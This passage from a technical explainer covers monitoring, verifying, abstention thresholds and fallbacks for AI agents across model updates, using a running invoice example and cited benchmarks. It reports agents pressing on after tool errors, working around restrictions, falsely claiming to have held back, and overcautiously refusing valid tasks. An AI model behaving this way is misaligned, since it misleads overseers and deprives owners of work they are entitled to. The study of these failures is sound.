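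Suppose 99% of the invoice agent's runs succeed, and the scores for one run suggest an 80% chance of success. Then *M* = 0.2/0.8 × 0.99/0.01 ≈ 25, so such scores are about 25 times as common among failed runs as among successful ones. An 80% chance of success is therefore a warning sign for an agent that nearly always succeeds.

The threshold includes a safety margin because the second group may be unrepresentative by chance. For an overall false alarm limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues' usual settings require at least 116 successful runs in that group. With exactly 116, the threshold is the highest *M* that any of them reached. It would be too low only if all 116 runs stayed below the level that 4.5% of successful runs exceed. The probability of that is 0.955¹¹⁶, or about 0.5%, which added to the 4.5% gives the 5% limit. Ville's inequality would give a threshold without the second group,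 but only if *M* were exact, and here it is estimated. In two of the three main tests, using the inequality anyway raised too many false alarms.

The researchers tested the method with three systems on six sets of questions and mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several documents, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of good runs. The method flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the good ones. The verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of the failing runs, but also 60% of the good ones. An owner who could tolerate only 5% false alarms would catch far fewer failures.

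The guarantee applies only while successful live runs resemble the successful runs in the second group. Every test kept the same agent throughout. If an updated invoice agent explains itself differently or uses its tools in a new order, the verifier may give its good runs lower scores. If the share of good runs that set off an alarm then rises from 5% to 20%, the clerks get about 190 false alarms a day instead of 50.

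They would notice that, but they might not notice if the verifier started missing failures. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a verifier that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. If the new version describes its misreadings more convincingly, the verifier could miss most of them without exceeding the false alarm limit.

The owner therefore has to repeat the calibration with runs of the new version, which the canary evaluation can supply before release. The 116 successful runs are easy to get, but training the ratio also requires failed runs. At an error rate of 1%, the owner would need about 10,000 invoices with known answers to collect 100 failures. Difficult invoices can provide failures faster, and training the ratio on them doesn't affect the guarantee, but the runs that set the threshold must still resemble ordinary work. An update to the verifier also requires a new calibration.

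Using a different model as the verifier doesn't ensure independent judgement. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict the agents' success before the work began, and all three were too optimistic. They made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Whether the verifier catches an error also depends on its input. If it receives only the agent's statement that the total is €7,100, it has no evidence that the figure is wrong. If it receives the scan, it may read €1,100 and give the step a low score. Including the two items would give it another way to find the error.

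### Checks that use no model

Some errors break a rule that an ordinary program can test. The program works the same way after a model update, uses almost no compute, and gives the same result however convincing the agent's explanation is.

The most basic check compares the agent's output with a schema, a description of the form it must take. For example, the amount must be a positive number and the due date must be a real date. This catches an update that changes the output format, but an amount of €7,100 would pass even if it were wrong.

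Account numbers often include a stronger check. An international bank account number, or IBAN, has two digits chosen so that the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading one digit changes the rearranged number by *d* × 10ᵏ, where *d* is between 1 and 9. That change is never divisible by 97, so the program catches every single-digit misreading. The check doesn't show whether a valid account belongs to the right supplier, so the harness should also compare the account number with the company's records.

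The program can check the amount by adding up the items. Here, €650 + €450 is €1,100, not €7,100, so the harness holds the payment. This check works only if the model has read the items correctly. A model that has already given €7,100 as the total might misread the first item as €6,650, and then the sum would match. The owner can reduce this risk by extracting the items in a separate call that doesn't include the total, or with conventional text-recognition software.

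Comparing the invoice with the purchase order is safer, because the order amount comes from the company's own database. If the company ordered goods for €1,100, an invoice for €7,100 needs an explanation, even if its items are consistent.

These rules also raise false alarms. A discount, a delivery charge or rounding can make a correct invoice fail the addition check. An update can change how often this happens, for instance if the new version starts listing discounts as separate items. The owner should therefore run the rules on the canary invoices too.

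For a coding agent, software tests can reveal a failing run while it is under way. The harness can run them after each change and block publication of a program that fails. The tests cover only what their writers thought of. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit them.

After an action, the harness can look up the resulting state to check that the agent's decision was carried out, but this doesn't show whether the decision was right. The check reveals a missing or duplicate payment, as in the earlier example of the lost confirmation. In this case, though, the bank would confirm one payment of €7,100, as the agent requested.

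A program can also check whether the agent did the work it reports. Smyth and colleagues used software to measure how much of the material each agent had read. The software found the lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as read if any of its unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This standard is generous, because an agent could meet it after seeing one line of a long document. Even so, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

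Before it releases a payment, the invoice agent's harness could similarly compare the attachments in the supplier's email with those the agent opened. That would catch an agent that couldn't open the invoice and took the amount from the covering email instead.

All of these checks need a second figure or a record to compare with the model's reading. Suppose the faint scan listed only one item, so that €1,100 appeared as both the item price and the total, and the company had never issued an order for it. If the model misread both figures as €7,100, the amount would be in a valid format, the item would match the total, and the bank would confirm the payment. Only the scan itself would show the error, and a person or a system other than the updated model would have to read it.

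## When should an agent abstain, and can it be trained to?

Having a clerk read every scan would catch the misread total, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent. The agent should abstain only when the risk of a mistake outweighs the burden of handing the task over. Deciding this requires an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of being right, and a model update can distort that estimate. Many agents also continue after seeing a reason to stop.

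### The abstention threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has read an invoice correctly. A correct payment gains the company *B*, a wrong one loses *L*, and passing the invoice to a clerk costs *c*. On average, acting is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and handing over is worth −*c*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > (*L* − *c*)/(*B* + *L*).

The computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed this kind of trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

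Suppose a correct payment saves €4 of staff time, a wrong one costs €400 and a handover costs €6. The agent should then pay only if it is at least 97.5% sure that the payment is correct (394/404). This threshold depends mainly on the cost of a mistake. If staff can still cancel the payment and a mistake costs only €40, the threshold falls to 77%. It also depends on how busy the clerks are. If a handover costs €20 because they are busy, and a mistake still costs €400, the threshold is 94%. One agent may therefore need several thresholds, with the strictest for actions that nobody can undo.

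Suppose the agent states a confidence of 98% for a group of scans. If that figure is accurate, paying is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 400 = −€4.08 per invoice, which is better than the −€6 of a handover. An update then lowers the agent's true accuracy on these scans to 90% but leaves its stated confidence at 98%. Paying is now worth 0.90 × 4 − 0.10 × 400 = −€36.40. The rule still works, but the agent applies it to the wrong confidence figure, which is above the threshold, so it still pays. Each payment costs the company an average of €30.40 more than a handover would have.

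The rule applies when the agent commits to an action. Before that, it may be able to improve its estimate with little effort. Suppose the agent is only 60% sure it has read an amount correctly, but can find out by checking the purchase order. Paying at once is worth −€157.60, and handing over at once is worth −€6. Checking the order first, then paying if the reading was right and handing over if it was wrong, is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = €0. A low chance of success early in a task is therefore a reason to gather evidence, if the agent can do so without changing anything.

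In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that can stop at any point while it works on an answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward in between. On this scale, the reward for a handover in the invoice example is (*L* − *c*)/(*B* + *L*), the threshold derived above. They prove that if the model's chance of success is known perfectly, stopping whenever that chance falls below the reward for stopping is never worse on average than always finishing. A single check at a later, fixed point can do better than this rule if doubtful runs often recover.

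### Certifying a threshold, and doing it again after an update

An owner who doesn't trust the agent's stated confidence can choose a threshold for abstaining by measuring errors directly. The relevant measures are coverage, the share of cases in which the agent acts, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Neither means much alone, because an agent that abstains on everything makes no errors but also has no coverage.

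Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use a procedure called Learn-then-Test to certify thresholds for small language models that choose from a list of options:

1. Divide cases with known answers into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a score that estimates the risk of an error, and to propose several thresholds.
3. Test the thresholds on the second half, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if its selective risk is below the limit with 90% confidence.
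4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

Stopping at the first failure lets the owner test many thresholds without raising the risk of certifying a bad one. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee assumes that live cases resemble the calibration cases. It covers the average error rate among the cases the agent acts on, so the error rate for one type of invoice can still exceed the limit.

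For the invoice agent, certifying a selective risk below 2.5% takes 91 invoices above the threshold with no errors, because an agent with a 2.5% error rate would have just under a 10% chance (0.975⁹¹) of making none. With one error, it takes 155 invoices. An agent whose true error rate is 1% would pass the 91-invoice test only 40% of the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the owner needs about 520 invoices above the threshold and can allow up to eight errors. If the agent acts on 60% of invoices, the owner must collect nearly 900 with known answers.

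After an update, the old certificate describes a model that is no longer in use, so the owner has to certify the new one. Saeed and colleagues' results show that certification can fail when the sample is too small. With a limit of 5% and 400 cases in the second half, their main method failed to certify any threshold in five of six runs and abstained on nearly everything. They also trained the models on new kinds of task and certified a new threshold for each, with a limit of 10% and only 160 cases. On its original tasks, the smaller model acted on 64.5% of cases and got 11.6% of those wrong. On one of the new tasks, sorting financial news, it acted on 1.2% of cases and got 40% of them wrong, which is two errors in five. The procedure allows some failures by chance, but an owner would learn little from a certificate this fragile.

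Training can also change how often a model abstains without changing its accuracy much, so an accuracy test may not reveal the change. Saeed and colleagues trained the larger model three times with the same recipe but different random seeds. All three copies were right about 91% of the time on ordinary cases. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the copies abstained on 72%, 14% and 38% of cases.

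Certification also depends on the score. When Saeed and colleagues changed the inputs, a threshold on the model's highest probability broke the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests on the smaller model. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities broke it in five. Applying the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary cases and one on deliberately different ones, did slightly better. They found this last rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

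### Agents that see the problem and carry on

A threshold in the harness works only for risks that someone has quantified. For anything else, such as contradictory instructions or a verification service that is down, the agent has to recognise that it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models do this.

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as removing a required tool or making two records disagree, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A program checks whether the agent carried out a critical action, and a language model checks whether the agent declined or raised the problem in its final message. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

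The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. They were no more careful on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report. The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, and developers have since replaced several of them, so the figures don't measure current models.

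Abstaining was harder when evidence conflicted than when a tool was missing. The models passed only 28% of the pairs involving conflicting evidence, compared with 67% of those involving a missing tool. The faint invoice is a case of conflicting evidence, because its items contradict the total that the agent reads.

Agents abstained properly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 19.7% they delivered a result as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8% they took no critical action but didn't explain why. Stopping without explanation is harmless at first, but it gives a clerk nothing to act on. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved changing something. A harness that relied on the agent's message would record these false reports as safe stops.

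Where the problem became visible only during the work, the agent continued after receiving the warning in a tool's output in 74% of the failing runs. In one task, the agent could cancel a trip only if a verification tool approved the traveller, but the tool returned only errors. GPT-5.5 called it five times, got five errors and cancelled the trip. Opus 4.7 never called it, did its own check with a different tool and also cancelled. The older GPT-5 tried four times and then refused. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million from an account holding $4,825, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low.

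Anthropic has seen similar behaviour outside benchmarks. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### Newer models that act better and abstain worse

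Liu and colleagues' results include several cases where one model replaced another in the same series:

| Update | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 74.6% → 75.0% | 69.8% → 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 76.9% → 87.4% | 67.8% → 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 82.4% → 87.0% | 52.1% → 42.8% |

An ordinary test of completed tasks would have shown all three updates as improvements. Each score is uncertain by about five or six points, so chance could explain part of the smaller changes. Claude and Gemini models instead gained 13 and 22 points at abstaining. But those comparisons are from a small model to a large one (Haiku to Opus and Flash to Pro), so they don't show what a customer would see after a routine update.

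A model may abstain less because its judgement has deteriorated or because it has become more inclined to act. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a method from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains, and *F* the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains needlessly. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

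*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c*′ = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling the two kinds of task apart, and a higher *c*′ means it is more inclined to act. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, *d*′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but *c*′ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, more than chance would explain. These values imply that the rate of needless stops fell from about 13% to 8%, and the rate of justified stops from about 56% to 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action would produce this pattern.

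If an agent has become more inclined to act, its owner can correct this with a stricter instruction or by letting the harness apply the threshold. If the agent has become worse at telling when to act (a lower *d*′), a stricter instruction mostly produces more needless stops, and the owner needs better evidence from another source.

The harness also affects abstention. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 to a different harness, its score on should-abstain tasks rose from 79.0% to 92.2% and its score on should-act tasks fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. They also changed the provider serving the model, so the harness may not explain all of the difference. Abstaining was also less repeatable than acting. Across three runs of GPT-5.5, 16.2% of should-abstain tasks had mixed results, compared with 9.6% of should-act tasks, so repeated runs matter even more when an owner tests abstention.

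### What an instruction can achieve

The easiest way to make an agent stop more often is to tell it to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' requests were well meant but left out important details.

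Each model worked under three prompts. The ordinary one didn't mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the strictest required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A language model then graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose the most, from 1.01 to 2.22, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but it quit 72% of the tasks.

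The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work. Most of the agents already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so quitting could not lower their scores much. The requests were also deliberately incomplete, so the test shows little about how often an agent would quit a clear, harmless one. If the invoice agent quit 72% of its tasks, the clerks would receive 720 invoices a day.

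Liu and colleagues' pairs do measure needless stops. They added a strict instruction to three models' prompts, having written it with knowledge of the situations in the benchmark:

| Model | Pairs passed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% → 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% → 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% → 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

The instruction helped the two models that had acted too readily. Opus 4.7 already abstained readily, and the instruction made it abstain from two in five of the tasks it should have done.

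These results suggest why a prompted behaviour may not survive an update. An instruction makes a model more cautious than it is by default, and the new version's default may differ. Models also differ in how far they comply. Under Bonagiri and colleagues' strict instruction, GPT-4o quit 57.6% of the tasks, its successor GPT-5 quit only 11.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-5 nevertheless had a higher safety score than GPT-4o, so an owner can't judge safety from how often a model quits. After each update, the owner should run paired tasks with and without the instruction, and rewrite it if it no longer changes the model's behaviour or now blocks good work.

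### Paying the model to abstain

Training could build abstention into the weights, so that it depends less on a prompt. The usual reward for tasks with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward a model should always guess, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while abstaining gets 0. If abstaining instead gets a reward *r*, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds *r*. A trainer can therefore set *r* to the threshold from the decision rule, which is 0.975 for the invoice agent.

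A high reward for abstaining can make the agent overcautious. Suppose the model reads 90% of faint scans correctly but can't tell its good readings from its bad ones. Its average reward is 0.90 for reading and 0.975 for abstaining, so it learns to abstain on every faint scan and gets no further practice at reading them. A trainer could start with a lower reward for abstaining and raise it as the model improves.

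Davidov and colleagues train a small separate network to predict, from the model's internal activity at each point in an answer, whether the final answer will be right. The model's own weights don't change. Generation stops when the prediction falls below the chosen reward. They tested this on competition mathematics with two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems on its own. When it could abstain on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for other methods. In the same test, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

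Even when Qwen2.5 answered only one problem in ten, 9% of its answers were wrong, far too many for irreversible payments. The small network learned to recognize failure from the internals of one version of the model. New weights can represent the same information differently, so the developer would have to retrain the network after every update. A company that rents a closed model can't build such a network.

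### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately and leave the threshold to the harness. The reward can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

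Only (*q* − *p*)² depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Honesty therefore earns the most.

The calibration reward isn't enough by itself, because a model could earn all of it by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore adds the calibration reward to the usual reward for correct answers. If the calibration reward is 1 minus the penalty, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 1 + *p*² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns only 1.

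Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for two estimates in *CALIBER*. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this with the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table gives the smaller model's results, using the estimate made after answering. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

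| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the answer format | 76.1% | 20.8 points | 0.64 |
| Reward for right answers only | 78.9% | 21.1 points | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 9.2 points | 0.75 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 2.8 points | 0.81 |

Rewarding right answers made the model more accurate, but its confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, while its AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

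Accurate confidence transferred poorly to unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model got about 5% right, and CALIBER's calibration error was 29.6 points, compared with 54.6 for RLCR. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, CALIBER's stated confidence was fairly accurate on average, with an error of 9.3 points, but its AUC was only 0.59. It was much better at estimating how many answers were wrong than at identifying which ones. Reading invoices is very different from school mathematics, so a company should expect a similar loss unless the developer also trained on documents.

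The Brier score also penalizes miscalibration only lightly at high confidence, the range that matters most for risky actions. If a model outputs 98% when the true probability is 90%, the extra penalty is only 0.08², or 0.0064. In the invoice example, the same mistake costs €30.40 per payment. A developer training a model for expensive, irreversible actions could use a reward based on the actions' actual costs, or a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

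### Training agents to ask

An agent that lacks one fact can sometimes ask for it instead of giving up the whole task. If asking a clerk costs €2 and the answer settles the amount, asking and then paying correctly is worth €2, compared with −€6 for a full handover. Training could reward the agent for finishing the task and subtract a small penalty for each question. The agent learns to ask about everything if there is no penalty, and to guess if the penalty is too high.

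Research on agents asking questions mostly concerns the start of a task. Liu and colleagues cite AskBench, a 2026 project that uses reinforcement learning to teach models when and what to ask, and earlier tests in which agents invented missing values instead of asking for them. They point out that this work doesn't cover problems that appear halfway through. The invoice agent may have already matched the order and reserved the money when it opens an attachment and finds that the account number is illegible.

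Overcaution is the usual risk here too. Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which safety training led models to refuse harmless requests. Training on matched pairs can reduce this risk, because the agent earns the same reward for asking about an illegible invoice as for paying the legible copy without asking.

### Practice with something missing

Developers can create paired tasks by taking one the agent can solve and making a copy that lacks a tool or file it needs. They then reward the agent for acting on the intact version and abstaining on the broken one.

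*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks this way but uses them to improve the harness, leaving the weights unchanged. It turns solvable tasks into impossible ones, collects the agent's failures, adapts the harness to them and generates new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. On held-out tasks, correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 83.3%. Completion of feasible tasks also rose, from 68.3% to 76.7%, so the agent didn't become safer just by refusing more.

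This approach needs no access to the weights, so a company that rents its model can use it. But the harness is fitted to one version's mistakes. A new version may make different mistakes, or it may already avoid the old ones and become overcautious, as Opus 4.7 did with the strict instruction. The company should keep the broken tasks and repeat the process after each update.

Practice with missing tools may not prepare an agent for a lost ability. A missing tool is visible because it no longer appears in the list the harness supplies, and models already handle that case best. When the model gets worse at reading scans, the tool list and the returned image stay the same, and the model reads a clear but wrong number.

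### Training for a regression

No one appears to have trained an agent specifically to notice that an update has weakened it and to stop. The methods above teach a model to judge tasks, tools and answers with the abilities it has during training. Saeed and colleagues come closest. Their system accepts new training only if accuracy on earlier tasks falls by no more than five points, and then certifies new abstention thresholds, but it doesn't teach the model to detect its own decline.

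A developer could try to train abstention directly by damaging many copies of a model, for instance by compressing them or adding noise to their weights. Training would reward each copy for abstaining on tasks it could no longer do and for acting on the rest. The copies would need different kinds of damage, or the model might learn to recognise only the effects of one kind. The developer would then test the result with a kind of damage not used in training.

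Even if this training worked, the next update would change the weights that hold the learned caution, so the developer would have to repeat the training at the end of every update, and customers would have to trust that it had. A customer can protect itself more simply by keeping the threshold in the harness and certifying it for only one model version at a time. When the version changes, the harness stops relying on the model's confidence for irreversible actions until the customer has certified a new threshold on enough cases with known answers.

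## What should the agent fall back to?

A company that stops relying on a new model version still has to pay its suppliers. Its options range from swapping the model, which leaves the agent as free to act as before, to halting the agent. The table lists them from least to most restrictive.

| Fallback | What must be ready | What it loses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model version | Access to the old version, with the prompt and settings that went with it | Whatever the update improved | The provider has retired it, or the fault is in the harness or servers |
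| Another provider's model | A contract, a tested prompt, and separate canary results and thresholds | Often some accuracy, plus the cost of keeping it tested | It makes the same mistakes, or one event removes both models |
| Same model, reversible actions only | Permissions the harness can withdraw at once, and tools that can draft or undo | Speed, and clerks' time for approvals | Nobody reviews the drafts, or the time for undoing runs out |
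| Simple rule-based program | Written rules and machine-readable input | Every case the rules don't cover | The inputs change and the rules no longer fit |
| Halt in a safe state | A record of what is half done, and people to take over | All of the agent's work | Delay is harmful, or too few people are free |

Swapping the model helps only if the model caused the fault. The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning in Claude Code was in the harness, so an older model would probably have lost its reasoning too. Restricting the agent to reversible actions limits the harm whatever the cause, so an owner who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong should restrict the agent first and look for a replacement model afterwards. The owner can also swap the model for doubtful cases only, but this brought a clear net gain in just one of Sheng and Lu's three trials.

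A rule-based program is the most predictable replacement. Control engineers use the same idea in the Simplex architecture, where a simple controller stands by for a complex one. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 daily invoices arrive as electronic files with the amount in a fixed field. A program can read and pay those without error and leave the other 400 to clerks. As before, a correct payment saves €4, a wrong one costs €400, and a handover costs €6, or €20 if the clerks are overloaded. The daily results would be:

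| Arrangement | Clerks have time | Clerks are overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| New version, unrestricted | −€12,160 | −€12,160 |
| Old version | −€40 | −€40 |
| Program pays 600, clerks handle 400 | €0 | −€5,600 |
| Agent halted, clerks handle everything | −€6,000 | −€20,000 |

If the clerks can't handle the agent's work, halting the agent does more harm than leaving the faulty version running. The company needs a fallback between these two options, and it has to build it before the fault appears.

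### When the model disappears

An owner may need a fallback even when the model works perfectly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the directive as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department told one company that it now needed an export licence.

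The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

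No canary evaluation could have predicted this. An owner with a tested configuration for an older Claude model could have switched back that evening, but one whose only backup was Mythos 5 would have lost both models at once. Even an older model could run short of capacity, because many other customers may switch to it in the same hour. A second provider protects against trouble at the first, but not against an order that covers several American companies. An open-weight model on the owner's own computers is the hardest fallback to take away, even if it is less capable.

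Fable 5 also returned with its own fallback. When its new safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The company acknowledges that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Two models may therefore work on one task, so the harness should log each notice and apply the abstention threshold for the model that answered.

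### Why going back is harder for an agent

With much ordinary software, restoring the old program restores the old behaviour. But an agent's old model may no longer be available, because providers retire models on their own schedule. Before updating, the owner should find out when the old model will be retired and finish testing the new one well before that date.

Engineers often also rewrite the prompt to suit a new model, so restoring the old model with the new prompt creates a combination that nobody has tested. The owner should store the model name, prompt, tool descriptions and settings as one package and restore them together. The owner should still rerun the canary evaluation afterward, because a rollback is also an update.

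Tasks under way during the switch are another difficulty. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) describes a hypothetical fraud-detection agent whose tool gives a suspicious transaction a risk score of 8 out of 10. Before the agent acts on the score, engineers install an update that changes the scale to 0–100. The agent resumes with the stored 8, reads the new tool description, takes the score to mean 8 out of 100, and lets the transaction through without crashing or showing a warning. A policy change can do similar damage if the agent treats a human approval given under the old rules as valid under the new ones.

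Van Dongen and Guardiani, whose company Restate sells software for this, propose keeping every version of the agent unchanged and letting each task finish on the version that started it. New tasks go to the latest version. This prevents mix-ups after a good update, but after a bad one it keeps unfinished tasks on the faulty version, perhaps for weeks if they are waiting for approval. They therefore also let operators move a task to another version or cancel and restart it. Restarting is simplest if the task hasn't changed anything outside the agent. Otherwise the harness must first check which actions went through. Keeping old agent code also doesn't help if the provider has withdrawn the model it calls.

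If the new version stored a wrong discount rule for a supplier, or entered €7,100 in the ledger for an invoice of €1,100, the old version will then treat those records as correct. To prevent this, the harness can label every memory entry and record with the version that wrote it, and set aside everything the faulty version wrote until a clerk reviews it. Until that review, the old version also can't use correct entries the faulty version wrote, such as a supplier's new address.

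Rolling back doesn't recover money the bank has already sent, but the company can use the same version labels to list the affected payments and ask suppliers to return the excess.

### How road vehicles do it

Carmakers and regulators have worked out fallbacks in more detail than AI developers have. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 system may depend on a person to take over, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach that condition by itself. Stopping in the lane, leaving the traffic lane and driving back to the depot can all qualify, and the best choice depends on the traffic.

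Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, the system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request, then begins to slow down in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. In a severe failure, it may begin immediately. After such a stop, the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine. An agent's harness could follow the same sequence, with a deadline after which it moves to the safe state whether or not anyone has answered the alarm.

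Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how the company quickly reversed a faulty update. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of drivers testing its driver-assistance features. A communication fault between two chips made the car's neural networks run irregularly, so the software could misjudge how other vehicles were moving and brake for no reason. Drivers began to report this the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it disabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, went back to earlier software, or did both. It reproduced the fault that evening, began sending out a repaired version on Monday and decided on a recall on Tuesday. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

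This was easier than it would be for the invoice agent because the old software still existed, drivers noticed false braking at once, and engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. A false braking event also leaves no wrong record for the old software to act on the next day. But the fallback had a drawback, because a car without emergency braking won't brake automatically for a real obstacle either. An agent's owner faces the same choice when an update makes a verifier raise too many false alarms, since switching the verifier off also removes its protection.

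The driverless taxi company Waymo dealt with a regression more slowly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing because their software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks later. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime. Waymo didn't report going back to the earlier release.

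A narrower fallback would not have required diagnosing the problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, recounts that the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop driving during the usual school pickup and drop-off times.

Waymo has since several times restricted where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater on a fast road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding, long before it had a final repair. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to stop processing scans but continue with electronic invoices. This works only if the harness can recognise a scan without using the model.

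In November 2026, Waymo stopped all driverless freeway rides in the US but continued on city streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, after several drove into construction zones, and that Waymo extended the pause to its other markets. The pause did not follow from a known regression. Waymo's cars had also driven into closed lanes in the spring, and neither the company nor the regulator has publicly blamed an update for the autumn incidents.

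### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is less specific than the UN regulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and they may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" means that providers can meet the requirement in other ways. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or the system leaves set boundaries.

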